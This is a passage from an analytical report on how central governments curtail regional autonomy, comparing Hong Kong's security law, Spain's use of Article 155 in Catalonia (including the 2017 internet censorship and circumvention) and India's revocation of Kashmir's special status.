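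Moscow still relies on regional money and officials to recruit volunteers for the war. Regions help pay the signing bonuses, which range from 300,000 rubles in Komi to 4.1 million in St Petersburg. In March 2026 the governor of Ryazan ordered larger local companies to supply two to five recruits each. Some regions have cut the bonuses as their money ran short, and Moscow has responded by pressing them to keep recruiting. No governor is known to have openly refused, and any who did could lose the job the same day.

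## Autonomy that the center interprets, as in Hong Kong

Moscow passed a series of laws to take back what its regions had gained, whereas Beijing brought Hong Kong under much closer control without changing any of the 160 articles of the city's charter, because the charter had always let Beijing decide what those articles meant. In this form of revocable autonomy, the center sets out a region's powers in writing and the region exercises them, but a central body ultimately decides what the text means.

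### The promise and its interpreter

Britain ruled Hong Kong as a colony until 1997. The *Joint Declaration on the Question of Hong Kong* (1984, reproduced by the USC US-China Institute), the treaty that arranged the handover, promised the city "a high degree of autonomy" in everything except defense and foreign affairs. Hong Kong would keep its own courts, police, currency, customs and taxes, and these policies would stay unchanged for 50 years. The treaty named no court or arbitrator for disputes and left China's legislature, the National People's Congress, to write the promises into a Basic Law.

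The *Basic Law of the Hong Kong Special Administrative Region* (1990), in the translation provided by the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, lets Hong Kong's top court give final judgment. But Article 158 gives the power to interpret the law to the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress, a smaller body that acts between the Congress's yearly sessions. Hong Kong's judges may interpret provisions within the city's autonomy. If a judgment depends on a provision about the central government's responsibilities or its relationship with the city, they must ask the Standing Committee to interpret it before giving final judgment, and follow its answer.

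Under Article 18, national laws apply in Hong Kong only if the Standing Committee lists them in Annex III. The Committee must first consult the city's government, and may add only laws on defense, foreign affairs and "other matters outside the limits of the autonomy". Whether a matter lies outside those limits is a question of interpretation, so in practice Beijing decides that too. Beijing also appoints the chief executive, who heads the city's government, and the principal officials, including the police commissioner.

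The Standing Committee first used its power of interpretation in 1999, at the Hong Kong government's request, to override the top court's reading of who had the right to live in the city. Its 2004 interpretation, which appears in China Daily's *Basic Law of the Hong Kong Special Administrative Region* (2016), went further. The Basic Law allowed Hong Kong to change how it elected its legislature from 2007 if two thirds of the members and the chief executive agreed. It required the city only to report the change to Beijing "for the record", but the Committee read this to mean that Beijing must first decide whether any change was needed.

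Hong Kong could still refuse Beijing by not passing laws it was required to pass and by voting down Beijing's proposals. Article 23 required the city to pass laws "on its own" against treason, secession and subversion. When its government tried in 2003, about half a million people marched, a pro-business party withdrew its support and the government dropped the bill. For the next 17 years the city did not pass the laws. In 2015 its legislators voted down Beijing's plan for electing the chief executive, under which a committee would have screened the candidates.

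### A security law made in Beijing

In 2019 a bill to allow extradition to mainland China set off months of enormous protests, some of them violent. The government withdrew the bill, and that November the democratic opposition won nearly all of the city's district councils.

Beijing responded with its own law. According to Brand Hong Kong's official factsheet, *Law on Safeguarding National Security in Hong Kong* (2023), the Congress instructed the Standing Committee on 28 May 2020 to write the law, and the Committee passed it on 30 June for inclusion in Annex III. The chief executive promulgated it the same day, and the city's legislature never voted on it. Human Rights in China, an advocacy group, says the people of Hong Kong first saw the text when it took effect at eleven that night.

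*The Law of the People's Republic of China on Safeguarding National Security* (2020), in the Hong Kong government's official English version, creates four groups of offenses: secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces. The heaviest penalty is life imprisonment. Secession need not involve force, and subversion covers "seriously interfering in" the work of the central or city government by any unlawful means. Asking a foreign country to impose sanctions counts as collusion, even if the request comes from a foreigner living abroad.

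The law also set up a separate chain of command for national security cases. A committee chaired by the chief executive directs the work, with an adviser from Beijing at its meetings, and nobody can challenge its decisions in court. The chief executive appoints the head of the police's security department after seeking the written opinion of Beijing's new security office in the city. The chief executive also picks the judges who may hear these cases, for one year at a time, and a judge who makes a statement "endangering national security" must be removed from the list. Defendants get bail only if a judge has sufficient grounds to believe they will not reoffend. Beijing's office can take over a case and send it to a mainland court if the case is complex because of foreign involvement or if the city cannot enforce the law.

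| Subject | Basic Law | National Security Law |
|---|---|---|
| Security offenses | Hong Kong legislates "on its own" | Beijing legislates, and conflicting local law gives way |
| Beijing's offices in the city | Staff obey local law | Local police and courts have no jurisdiction over what security staff do on duty |
| Prosecution | The justice department decides, free from interference | Appointing a security prosecutor requires the committee's consent |
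| Trial | The principle of trial by jury continues | The justice secretary can order trial by three judges |
| Public spending | The legislature approves it | A special security fund is exempt from the usual limits |

Papen took over Prussia's police by replacing their commanders, but Beijing left most of Hong Kong's officials in place and gave a few new posts authority over the cases it cared about. Local police, prosecutors and judges still did most of the work, and few resigned in protest. In February 2021, Hong Kong's top court ruled that it could not review the national security law against the Basic Law, which removed the most obvious legal ground for refusing to enforce the security law.

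### How the opposition lost its institutions

In July 2020 more than 600,000 people voted in an unofficial primary held by the democratic parties, which hoped to win more than 35 of the legislature's 70 seats. Some of the organizers wanted to use such a majority to reject the budget and force the chief executive to resign. Articles 50 to 52 of the Basic Law require a resignation if the chief executive dissolves a legislature for refusing the budget and the newly elected one refuses it again. The government postponed the election for a year, citing the pandemic, and in early 2021 prosecutors charged 47 people with conspiracy to commit subversion. Thirty-one pleaded guilty, and in May 2024 the judges convicted 14 of the other 16, holding that vetoing budgets regardless of their merits would be an abuse of power and thus unlawful, even without violence. The 45 received sentences ranging from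 four years and two months to ten years. Eleven of them won permission in August 2026 to appeal to the top court, but the blogger biglychee (2026), in *In the courts*, points out that the Standing Committee could override a ruling in their favor.

In March 2021 the Standing Committee rewrote the electoral annexes of the Basic Law. Voters directly elected 20 of the new legislature's 90 members, down from 35 of 70. A largely pro-Beijing committee chose another 40. A vetting panel, relying on reports from the security police, decided who could stand. Turnout fell from 58 percent in 2016 to 30 percent in December 2021. Two years later, direct elections filled only 88 of the 470 district council seats.

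In March 2024, the legislature, which had no opposition left, unanimously passed its own security ordinance under Article 23 in eleven days. The ordinance added offenses such as espionage and external interference, and raised the maximum sentence for sedition from two years to seven, or ten where foreign forces are involved. Prosecutors had already been using the colonial sedition law. ChinaFile's *Three Years in, Hong Kong's National Security Law* (2023) describes three people jailed that year for selling self-published books about the 2019 protests.

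The Civic Party voted to dissolve in 2023, the League of Social Democrats did so in June 2025, and the Democratic Party, once the largest opposition party, followed that December. Senior members of the Democratic Party told journalists that people speaking for Beijing had urged them to disband.

Beijing's power to interpret the law can affect a single trial, as it did in the case of Jimmy Lai, who founded *Apple Daily*, a popular newspaper critical of the Communist Party. The paper closed in June 2021 after the authorities froze its accounts, leaving staff unsure they would be paid. In November 2022 Hong Kong's top court let a British barrister defend Lai. The chief executive then asked Beijing to interpret the security law. The Standing Committee replied that courts must first ask the chief executive whether admitting a foreign lawyer in such a case involves national security, and that if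 they do not ask, the security committee decides. The security committee advised against the barrister, and Lai's legal challenge failed because courts cannot review the committee's decisions.

Lai was convicted in December 2025 and sentenced in February 2026 to 20 years, the longest sentence so far under the law. ABC News' *Hong Kong court hears government's bid to seize millions in assets* (2026) reports that the government is now seeking more than 120 million Hong Kong dollars (about 15 million US dollars) of his assets. Lai's lawyer argues that this would be an extra punishment. The judges have put off their ruling by up to six months, according to The News International's *Jimmy Lai asset seizure gets postponed* (2026).

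By early April 2026 the police had arrested 394 people on suspicion of endangering national security, prosecutors had charged 208 and courts had convicted 180. These figures come from China's Ministry of State Security, as reported by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社 in *香港國安法公佈實施6年以來394人涉危害國安被捕* (2026). Reuters' *Awaiting Justice* cites judiciary figures of about 260 security cases in court by December 2025, so the two counts evidently measure different things. The security bureau refused to give Reuters detailed data. In November 2026 the activist Joshua Wong received a second sentence, of ten years, two months before his expected release. He has appealed, according to ABC News' *Joshua Wong appeals his 10-year prison term* (2026).

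### Whether Beijing broke its promise

The Chinese government bases its position on sovereignty. The Chinese Embassy in the UK's *Embassy Spokesperson on the UK's Six-monthly Report on Hong Kong* (2026) describes the Joint Declaration as essentially an agreement on China's resumption of sovereignty, which gives Britain no right to interfere. On this view, Beijing granted the city its autonomy and never included security in it. Hong Kong had failed for 23 years to pass the laws that Article 23 required, and its officials blame foreign-backed activists for the unrest of 2019. In a statement published by Hong Kong's Information Services Department as *鄧炳強：黃之鋒案鐵證如山* (2026), the city's security secretary begins his accusations against Joshua Wong with the campaign that stopped a plan for national education in schools. The Hong Kong government also says that no country's constitution lets citizens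 subvert it, and that international human rights law allows limits on speech for national security.

Critics point out that Article 23 left security legislation to Hong Kong and that the Joint Declaration guaranteed freedom of speech, the press and assembly by law. After Wong's sentencing, the United States, Britain and eight other countries called his case an example of using the law against "political expression and participation".

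Beijing has a strong case that the Basic Law gave it the last word, and that every state protects itself against violent overthrow. Its claim that the law touches only a small minority of wrongdoers is weaker. In September 2026, a Hong Kong court jailed three organizers of the city's annual vigil for the victims of the 1989 Tiananmen killings. In its statement on the case, carried in 香港中通社's *香港政府強烈反對外部勢力抹黑法庭就"支聯會"案的判刑* (2026), the Hong Kong government said that the Party's leadership is the core of China's "basic system", so undermining it amounts to subversion. Several Hong Kong parties long campaigned peacefully to end one-party rule in China, but a party that did so now could hardly operate. The critics have the better case when the law is measured against the freedoms listed in 1984.

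Hong Kong's ordinary government still has some independence. The UK government's *Six-monthly report on Hong Kong 1 July to 31 December 2025* records that in September 2025 the legislature rejected a government bill on same-sex partnerships, the first such defeat since the electoral changes. The next month a court dismissed the security police's expert witness and acquitted a protester.

### Why economic independence was not enough

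Hong Kong has kept nearly all the economic arrangements it was promised. It still has its own convertible currency, free movement of capital, low taxes and common-law commercial courts. It also remains a separate customs territory, but the value of that status depends partly on other governments, and the United States stopped giving it separate treatment in 2020. China's Ministry of State Security boasts that the city still ranks as the world's freest economy and third-ranked financial center.

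Hong Kong had more fiscal autonomy than any Chinese province or Russian region. The Basic Law forbids Beijing to tax the city or take any of its revenue. This protected the city's budget but gave it little to bargain with because, unlike Holland under Alba, it had no taxes to withhold from the central government.

Beijing needed Hong Kong's financial system, through which Chinese companies raise foreign capital, and the system would be hard to seize and easy to wreck. Hong Kong still lost, and the people who could have withheld the system had little reason to do so. They were bankers, investors and company owners, most of whom had reason to stay as long as contracts held and capital could move, and many also did business on the mainland. The legislators and protesters who wanted to resist Beijing controlled none of it. Economic autonomy may have made Beijing more cautious before 2020, though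 nobody can show by how much. In Hong Kong, markets seem to have protected only the kinds of autonomy they depend on, such as enforceable contracts and the free movement of capital.

### Surveillance and AI

Hong Kong has no equivalent of the mainland's national internet filter, and most foreign sites still open. Article 43 of the security law lets the security police search electronic devices and order publishers or service providers to delete information. They need the chief executive's approval, but not a judge's, to intercept communications. Internet providers began blocking individual sites in January 2021, starting with one that published personal details of police officers. In 2024 the government won an injunction against the protest song "Glory to Hong Kong", and YouTube blocked 32 videos of it in the city.

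The Hong Kong police had nearly 4,000 cameras in a new street network by late 2025 and planned to have 60,000 by 2028, with AI to help identify suspects. They also report receiving more than 1.1 million tip-offs on national security by the end of 2025, or nearly 2,800 for every arrest. AI could sort these messages cheaply. But the main arrests, the closure of *Apple Daily* and the electoral changes all came before most of the new cameras and before capable AI models. Beijing ended organized opposition through its authority over a few dozen offices, and AI may matter more for preventing that opposition from returning.

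The city's access to AI depends on decisions made elsewhere. OpenAI never opened ChatGPT to Hong Kong, and in July 2024 it began blocking software connections from there as well. Anthropic also left the city off its list of supported places. Residents have turned to Chinese models or to services that resell Western ones. In February 2025, a government-funded center led by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology released a local model based on an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The center then produced a public chatbot and a writing assistant for civil servants. The city also has a publicly owned supercomputing center.

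Hong Kong therefore has its own money, computing power and AI model, a combination few regions can match. These resources do not help it refuse Beijing's demands, because the chief executive who controls them answers to Beijing.

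## Autonomy that the center can suspend, as in Catalonia

Beijing decides what Hong Kong's charter means. In Spain, a Constitutional Court decides such questions, and Madrid cannot abolish a region's self-government by ordinary law. But the constitution that guarantees self-government also lets the national government take over a region that breaks the law. Spain's regions therefore stand somewhere between the member states of a federation and a territory with revocable autonomy, because the center can suspend their powers but is supposed to restore them.

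Spain's central government has suspended a region's autonomy once, in Catalonia, a rich region of 7.5 million people with its own language, parliament and police force. It took over the Catalan government in October 2017 and handed it back in June 2018 to the same political movement it had removed.

### Article 155

Article 155 of the 1978 constitution applies when a region fails to meet its legal obligations or seriously harms Spain's general interest. The government must first send the region's president a formal complaint. If the reply does not satisfy it, the government can ask the Senate, the upper house, for approval by an absolute majority. It may then take the "necessary" measures and give orders to every authority in the region. The article does not list the measures or set a time limit. Before 2017 the government had sent only one formal complaint, to the Canary Islands in 1989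 over customs duties, and the islands complied.

The drafters of Spain's constitution took Article 155 almost word for word from Article 37 of the West German constitution, a provision Germany has never used. The German version requires approval from the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments. In Spain, voters elect about four fifths of the senators directly and regional parliaments appoint the rest. In 2017 the conservative People's Party (PP), which governed Spain without a majority in the lower house, had an absolute majority in the Senate. The safeguard was therefore much weaker in Spain, where the ruling party could approve its own request.

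### From the referendum laws to direct rule

In 2006 Catalan voters approved a new statute that widened their government's powers. The PP challenged it, and in 2010 the Constitutional Court struck down or reinterpreted many of the statute's articles, which prompted huge protests in Barcelona. The Catalan government held a non-binding vote on independence in 2014. About 80 percent of the ballots favored independence, but turnout was low.

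Pro-independence parties won 72 of the 135 seats in the Catalan parliament in 2015, with just under 48 percent of the vote. On 6 September 2017 they passed a law calling a binding referendum for 1 October, with no minimum turnout, and soon afterward another law on how Catalonia would leave Spain. Most of the opposition walked out. The Constitutional Court suspended the referendum law on 7 September, but the Catalan government went ahead anyway.

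Madrid first took control of Catalonia's finances. Spain's tax agency collects the main taxes in Catalonia and passes on a share, and the region also relied on loans from a state fund because it could not borrow cheaply elsewhere. In mid-September the finance ministry began paying Catalan salaries and essential services directly and controlling the rest of the region's spending. The takeover was complete by 20 September. That day police raided Catalan ministries, arrested 14 people, including senior officials, and seized nearly ten million ballot papers. Madrid housed thousands of extra police on ships in Catalan ports.

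Volunteers bought about 10,000 ballot boxes in China, brought them in through France and hid them in homes and other private places, where the police never found them. Before the vote, people occupied the polling stations so that police could not lock them. A judge had ordered the Catalan police to keep the stations closed, but they mostly avoided using force. The national police and the Guardia Civil, a military police force, broke into dozens of stations.

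According to the organizers, 43.03 percent of the electorate voted, casting 2,044,038 votes for independence and about 177,000 against. Fewer than two in five registered voters chose independence. Most opponents stayed at home, so the 90 percent share for "yes" is a poor measure of Catalan opinion.

The number of injured is also disputed. Eureka Street, an Australian magazine, gives nearly 900, and the Catalan health department later counted more than 1,000. The department included everyone who sought treatment, some of them for bruises or anxiety attacks. Spanish ministers called the figures inflated, noted that only a handful of people had been hospitalized, and said more than 400 officers had been hurt, most of them lightly. Human Rights Watch concluded that police had used excessive force, and one man lost an eye to a rubber bullet.

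On 10 October the Catalan president, Carles Puigdemont, told parliament that Catalonia had won the right to independence, then suspended the effects to allow talks. Prime Minister Mariano Rajoy sent the formal complaint that Article 155 requires, asking whether Puigdemont had declared independence. Rajoy got no clear answer. On 27 October the Catalan parliament voted for independence by 70 to 10, with most of the opposition absent. Within the hour the Senate approved the use of Article 155 by 214 votes to 47, with the support of the Socialists, the main opposition party.

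Rajoy dismissed Puigdemont, his ministers and the Catalan police chief, dissolved the Catalan parliament and called an election for 21 December. Ministries in Madrid ran the Catalan departments. Catalan civil servants and police kept working, much as Prussia's had in 1932. Madrid now paid the Catalan officials' salaries, no other country recognized the new republic, and its leaders gave them no orders to resist. Puigdemont fled to Belgium, and judges jailed several of his colleagues.

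About 79 percent of voters turned out in December. Ciudadanos, which opposed independence, came first, but the pro-independence parties together won 70 seats with 47.5 percent of the vote. Puigdemont and his jailed deputy, Oriol Junqueras, were both allowed to stand, and both won seats. The courts then prevented Puigdemont from taking office from abroad, so the pro-independence parties chose Quim Torra as president instead. Direct rule ended when Torra's ministers took office in June 2018.

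### Madrid's case and the independence movement's case

The Spanish government argued that the constitution makes Spain indivisible and gives sovereignty to the whole Spanish people. It also argued that about 90 percent of those who voted in Catalonia had approved the constitution in 1978. Anyone who wants independence can campaign for a constitutional amendment. Amending Catalonia's own statute requires a two-thirds majority in its parliament, yet a majority with 53 percent of the seats passed laws that set the statute aside. Many Catalans who opposed independence felt that their own government had tried to strip them of their citizenship. Hundreds of thousands of people marched against independence in Barcelona a week after the referendum.

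Supporters of independence replied that legal routes had failed. Judges had struck down parts of the 2006 statute after voters approved it. Madrid had refused every request for a referendum, although Britain had agreed to one in Scotland. A constitutional amendment would have needed majorities in a national parliament where Catalans hold fewer than one seat in seven. Polls regularly showed that most Catalans, including many who would have voted against independence, wanted a negotiated referendum.

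Madrid had a much stronger legal case than the independence movement on the September laws and October declaration, and the movement never showed that most Catalans wanted independence. But the movement fairly complained that it had no realistic lawful route to a vote, and it was right to object to some of Madrid's methods. The Internet Governance Project, which says it is critical of all forms of ethnic nationalism, still judged the government's response disproportionate, especially its censorship of the internet.

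### The contest over websites and apps

Spain's postal service refused to deliver voting information, so the Catalan government had to tell 5.3 million people online where to vote. On 13 September the Guardia Civil entered the offices of the company hosting the official site, referendum.cat, and took the site down. Copies appeared at other addresses within days.

Police could switch off sites hosted in Spain, but in mid-September they apparently had no way to do so abroad, according to censura1oct (2017), a group of activists who tracked the blocking, so they turned to intermediaries. On 15 September a court ordered the foundation that runs the .cat domain to redirect a list of addresses to a police page and to block any .cat site that might contain information about the referendum. The second order would have required the foundation to monitor the content of every site it registered. Five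 days later police raided its offices, arrested a senior manager and held him for about 60 hours.

Internet providers blocked sites with addresses outside .cat. *Evidence of Internet Censorship during Catalonia's Independence Referendum* (2017), by OONI, which studies internet censorship worldwide, confirms that three providers blocked at least 25 sites from 25 September, when testing started, until the day of the vote. The evidence comes from volunteers who ran OONI's test software on their own connections.

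The providers used two blocking methods. A browser normally asks the provider's name server for a website's numerical address. Orange's Spanish network and Euskaltel set their name servers to give false answers, which a user could avoid by choosing another name server. Telefónica, the largest provider, inspected the traffic itself and replaced the requested page with a police notice. Its filter was easy to fool. According to *Internet censorship in the Catalan referendum*, a talk at the 34C3 hacker conference that December, the filter stopped watching a connection after 10 seconds, so a request sent after 11 seconds got through. But the organizers needed ordinary voters to reach the site, and few of them would learn such tricks.

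OONI's count of 25 sites is a minimum. EDRi's *No justification for internet censorship during Catalan referendum*, from a network of digital rights groups, counts more than 140 blocked domains and services, including campaign sites of legal political parties. EDRi says the blocking was fast because Spanish providers already had systems for blocking sites such as the Pirate Bay under court orders. On 23 September a judge also let the Guardia Civil block, without returning to court, any future site about the referendum that a member of the Catalan government publicized on social media.

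On 29 September, Catalonia's High Court ordered Google to delete an app that helped voters find their polling stations. Google complied, but *Catalonia referendum* (Citi FM, 2017) reports that the app still worked for people who already had it. *Spain's Guardia Civil enters the Catalan govt Telecommunications and IT Center* (Catalan News, 2017) reports that the next day the Guardia Civil entered the center that connected all Catalan government bodies to the internet, after ordering it to shut down 29 other apps.

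The polling-station finder survived because its designers had expected the police to block it and made it easy to copy. Voters typed in part of their identity number, their date of birth and their postcode. The browser put these through 1,715 rounds of a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length code that is very hard to reverse. The first characters of the code identified one of thousands of small files, each listing about 70 voters. The browser then decrypted the voter's polling station from that file. All the calculation took place on the voter's device, so anyone who copied the files had a complete working site.

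Volunteers put up well over a hundred copies of the referendum website. One was on IPFS, an experimental system that finds each file by a fingerprint of its contents instead of its location, so that any computer holding a copy can supply it. Voters could reach this copy without special software through an ordinary website, gateway.ipfs.io. Telefónica blocked that gateway for about a week, which also cut off a mass of unrelated material, but a second gateway, ipfs.io, still worked. Because anyone could download the files and guess inputs until one matched, the copying in effect exposed part of the identity numbers of millions of voters.

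The weakest part of the system was the online voter register, the only part that depended on a central server. On the morning of the vote, the Catalan government announced that people could vote at any station, so that closing one would not stop its voters from voting. This meant staff had to check each voter against the register to prevent double voting. OONI reports that Amazon took the register down in the first hours. The conference slides describe attackers flooding it with junk traffic, partly organized on a Spanish car forum, and hitting each new address within minutes. Staff kept going with mobile phones and neighbors' wifi. Some polling stations also lost their connections, although Madrid never shut down communications across the region, as India later did in Kashmir.

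Madrid generally disabled whatever depended on one company, office or server, but failed against things that many people held, such as the ballot boxes and copied files. AI would probably help a government most in finding copies, since software agents could find and list new sites faster than police did in 2017, but it would also help volunteers make them. AI would not have found a ballot box hidden in a neighbor's garage unless someone had mentioned it on a phone.

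### The 2019 decree and the spyware

In October 2019 the Supreme Court sentenced nine independence leaders to between 9 and 13 years in prison for sedition, and large protests followed. An anonymous group, Tsunami Democràtic, organized some of them through an app, and the software platform GitHub blocked access to the app in Spain at the authorities' request.

On 31 October the Socialist government of Pedro Sánchez, who had replaced Rajoy, issued a decree on digital administration. It added threats to public order to the exceptional cases in which the government could take over electronic networks and services, and it let officials order a service to stop before hearing from its provider. It also required public bodies to keep certain data, including health and tax records, on servers in the European Union, and barred identity systems based on blockchain-type technology until there was national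 regulation. Sánchez presented the decree as an answer to Catalan plans for a "digital republic", and the Catalan government challenged it in the Constitutional Court. The decree applied to every region and left each with its own computer systems, but it reduced the chance that any region could run an identity system outside Madrid's control.

*CatalanGate* (2022), a report by Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, found that at least 65 people connected with Catalan politics and civil society had been targeted with spyware or had it on their phones. They included Catalan presidents, legislators, members of the European Parliament and lawyers, and in some cases their relatives. At least 63 were targeted with Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group says it sells only to governments. Some of the attacks needed no click from the victim. Citizen Lab did not firmly attribute the operation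 to anyone, but found that circumstantial evidence suggested "a strong nexus with the government of Spain" (quoted in Spain in English, 2022).

The head of Spain's intelligence service then told a closed parliamentary committee that it had spied on 18 of these people with a judge's approval, including Pere Aragonès, who had since become president of Catalonia. The government dismissed her that May, after also revealing that someone had hacked the phones of Sánchez and his defense minister. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the other Catalan cases. In *The Pegasus spyware scandal* (2023), the political scientist José Javier Olivas Osuna criticizes Citizen Lab's methods, including its reliance on Catalan activists, and Citizen Lab corrected one case in December 2022. His criticism applies more to the total of 65 than to the 18 cases the intelligence service acknowledged. Those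 18 cases alone mean that Madrid could listen to a politician with whom its governing party was about to negotiate.

### Amnesty and money

Sánchez's government pardoned the jailed leaders in 2021 and later abolished the crime of sedition. After the 2023 election, Sánchez needed the votes of two pro-independence parties, Puigdemont's Junts and Junqueras's Esquerra Republicana (ERC). In exchange he promised an amnesty, which parliament passed in 2024.

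The Supreme Court refused to apply the amnesty to misuse of public funds, reasoning that the leaders had gained personally by paying for the referendum with public money instead of their own. It also argued that the vote could have harmed the European Union's finances, an argument the EU's top court rejected in July 2026. On 6 October the Constitutional Court overruled the Supreme Court by 7 votes to 5 (Catalan News, *Spain's Constitutional Court backs amnesty for Catalan leaders*, 2026). The Supreme Court then amnestied Junqueras and two others (Europa Press, *El Constitucional da por amnistiados a Junqueras, Turull y Romeva*, 2026), and on 23 November it closed the case against Puigdemont (The Brussels Times, *Spain's Supreme Court clears Catalan separatist Carles Puigdemont*, 2026). Puigdemont has announced that he will return to Catalonia on 12 December and go "straight to Parliament"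 (Catalan News, *Puigdemont to return to Catalonia on December 12*, 2026).

The leaders are returning to a Catalonia where pro-independence parties lost their majority in the regional parliament in 2024. A Socialist, Salvador Illa, now governs and is seeking more money and powers for the region within Spain.

Money remains Catalonia's weak point. On 4 September 2026 the joint council of the finance ministry and the regions approved a new financing system. Only Catalonia and the Canary Islands supported it, but that was enough because the ministry has half the votes. The system would give Catalonia an extra 4.7 billion euros a year but not control over tax collection (Serra 2026, *El nou finançament s'aprova avui malgrat el "no" de la majoria*). It still needed a law, and as of late November it had no majority in parliament (Molins 2026, *Finançament*). The Basque Country and Navarre already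 collect their own taxes and pay Madrid a share, so a finance ministry could not put the same financial pressure on them as it put on Catalonia in 2017.

The national election of 29 November probably ended Sánchez's financing plan for Catalonia. The PP and the far-right party Vox together won a majority, and the PP's leader, Alberto Núñez Feijóo, had promised to dismantle the plan (Ibáñez 2026, *Sánchez impone su financiación para Cataluña frente a las CCAA*). In Catalonia, the Socialists came first. ERC rose to 11 seats and Junts fell to five, but Serra Carné (2026), in *La mayoría de las derechas desfigura la legislatura catalana*, expects the Catalan parties' deals with the national government to vanish.

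### Why autonomy survived

Catalan institutions could not have kept their autonomy by refusing to cooperate. The Spanish government paid their staff and could dismiss their leaders, and when it did, officials put up almost no resistance. Catalonia was hardly stronger than Prussia had been in the respects that led to Prussia's defeat.

The main difference was that the central government needed votes. Rajoy led a minority government and could not pass his 2018 budget without the Basque Nationalist Party, which had Basque autonomy to protect and made ending direct rule a condition of its support. The Socialists, whose backing gave the takeover its broad majority, had pressed for an early election. Later, Sánchez could not govern without Catalan parties. This leverage belonged to parties in the national parliament, not the Catalan government, so it was not refusal in the strict sense. AI cannot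 remove it as long as a prime minister needs a majority that human deputies can withhold.

Law also limited the takeover. Rajoy tied it to an election, and nobody vetted the candidates, so he had to accept a result he disliked. In 2019 the Constitutional Court upheld nearly all the measures but held that a takeover under Article 155 must be temporary. A German court also limited what Spain could do when it refused in 2018 to extradite Puigdemont for rebellion. Because all 17 regions have self-government, including those the PP runs, abolishing it in one would have alarmed the rest.

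These protections depended on a central government that was willing or compelled to stay within the law. Spain's government was not captured in 2017, so the Catalan case does not show how a captured government would use Article 155. Vox wants to abolish regional self-government altogether, which would require a two-thirds vote in both chambers, a new election, another two-thirds vote and a referendum. Suspending one region's government under Article 155 requires only a formal complaint and an absolute majority in the Senate.

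## Autonomy revoked without regional consent, as in Kashmir

Spain's national government used a temporary power to run Catalonia for seven months and then restored its self-government. India's national government used a similar power in Jammu and Kashmir to end the state's special status and then abolish the state. India's constitution required the agreement of the state's representatives, but by then the national government was acting on their behalf.

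### What Article 370 required

Jammu and Kashmir, a mostly Muslim territory that both India and Pakistan claim, joined India in October 1947, when its ruler needed military help against invaders from Pakistan. He gave up control only over defense, foreign affairs and communications. Article 370 of the Indian constitution preserved this arrangement and set out how it could change. The Supreme Court of India's *In re: Article 370 of the Constitution* (2023) distinguishes several degrees of consent. The president had to consult the state government before extending constitutional provisions on those three subjects, and needed its agreement to extend provisions on other subjects. To end Article 370 itself, the president needed a recommendation from the state's constituent assembly, the body elected to write its constitution. That assembly dissolved in 1957 without making that recommendation.

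The state government's agreement was easier to obtain. Presidents issued more than forty orders extending parts of the Indian constitution to the state. In July 1986, while the center's appointed governor was running Jammu and Kashmir, one of these orders let the upper house of parliament give parliament power over subjects reserved to the state. By 2019 the state had lost much of its autonomy, but it still had its own constitution and reserved land ownership and government jobs for its permanent residents.

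### Two days in August 2019

In June 2018 Prime Minister Modi's BJP left Jammu and Kashmir's governing coalition, which collapsed. The governor took over and, in November, dissolved the legislature. In December the president imposed central rule, which gave the legislature's powers to the national parliament. His proclamation also suspended a rule, specific to the state, that required the legislature's consent before parliament could change the state's name, area or boundaries.

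On 5 August 2019 the president applied the whole Indian constitution to Jammu and Kashmir, with the governor agreeing on the state's behalf. The same order added a line to a separate article on definitions, so that "constituent assembly" in Article 370 would mean "legislative assembly". Neither assembly existed by then, but parliament held the legislative assembly's powers. The upper house therefore recommended that day, on the state's behalf, that Article 370 end. The lower house did the same on 6 August, and the president declared the article inoperative.

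Both houses also passed a bill dividing the state. Parliament must ask a state's legislature for its views before changing the state's boundaries, so each house stood in for the legislature and expressed a favorable view of the bill. On 31 October the state became two union territories, which the center governs much more directly than a state. Jammu and Kashmir would have a legislature, and Ladakh would not.

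### The Supreme Court's judgment and its critics

In December 2023 five judges unanimously upheld the revocation but rejected part of the method, holding that the government could not use a definitions clause to get around the procedure for changing Article 370. They also held that the president no longer needed anyone's recommendation to end the article. It was among the constitution's temporary provisions, and in the judges' view the constituent assembly's advice had never bound the president. They reasoned that the president's power survived the assembly's dissolution, because otherwise a temporary article would have become permanent.

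The petitioners found it odd that the president needed the state's agreement to extend a single provision but could abolish the whole arrangement alone. The judges answered that the agreement rule was meant to help the two governments work out a system for running the state. Open's *Triumph of the Union*, which welcomed the judgment, points out that by the court's reasoning the government's elaborate preparations had been unnecessary. ThePrint's *SC verdict on Article 370 settles J&K question* cites the jurist Fali Nariman, who thought parliament should have amended the constitution in the ordinary way, which requires a two-thirds vote in each house.

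The judges did not decide whether parliament may turn an entire state into union territories. The government's lawyer had promised to restore statehood to Jammu and Kashmir, though not to Ladakh, and the court relied on that promise. It ordered an election by 30 September 2024 and said that statehood should return "as soon as possible", without setting a date.

*In Article 370 Case, Supreme Court Set A Worrying Precedent For Federalism* (Sebastian, 2023) argues that a future government could downgrade a state run by its opponents, benefit for years, and avoid a ruling by promising to reverse the change. *Federalism, Permanent Changes, and the Article 370 Judgment* (2023), by a lawyer who had worked on the petitioners' case, proposes a narrower reading of the judgment. The court said that the center's actions during central rule must be reasonably connected to the purpose of that rule, which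 is to restore constitutional government. On this reading, the center could build a dam during central rule but could not permanently change a state's constitutional position. The lawyer had no confidence that future judges would agree.

Sebastian's fear seems better founded, since the court let the change of status stand. The judges also declined to examine whether central rule had been justified, because nobody had challenged it until the special status was gone. A consent requirement does little to protect a region if the center can choose who consents. For other states, the best legal protection is probably to challenge central rule immediately, as two did successfully in 2016.

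### The shutdown

Before the announcement, the authorities told tourists and Hindu pilgrims to leave. On 4 August they cut mobile phones, landlines and the internet in the Kashmir valley, then imposed a curfew. Police detained thousands of people, including three former chief ministers (heads of the state's elected government). They held Omar Abdullah for more than seven months and Mehbooba Mufti for 14. The BJP had left Mufti's coalition the year before.

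Jammu, the mainly Hindu region to the south, regained most services except mobile internet within about a week. The dates for the rest come mainly from Scroll.in's *Kashmir*, the Internet Society's *Regional shutdown* and *Jammu & Kashmir* from the tracker InternetShutdowns.in.

| Date | What the authorities restored |
|---|---|
| 18 August 2019 | Some landlines |
| 14 October 2019 | Calls on postpaid mobile phones in the valley |
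| 27 December 2019 | 4G mobile internet in Kargil, a district of Ladakh |
| 1 January 2020 | Text messages |
| 15 January 2020 | Broadband for institutions providing essential services |
| 18 January 2020 | Calls and texts on prepaid phones, and slow 2G data for 153 approved websites in Jammu and two valley districts |
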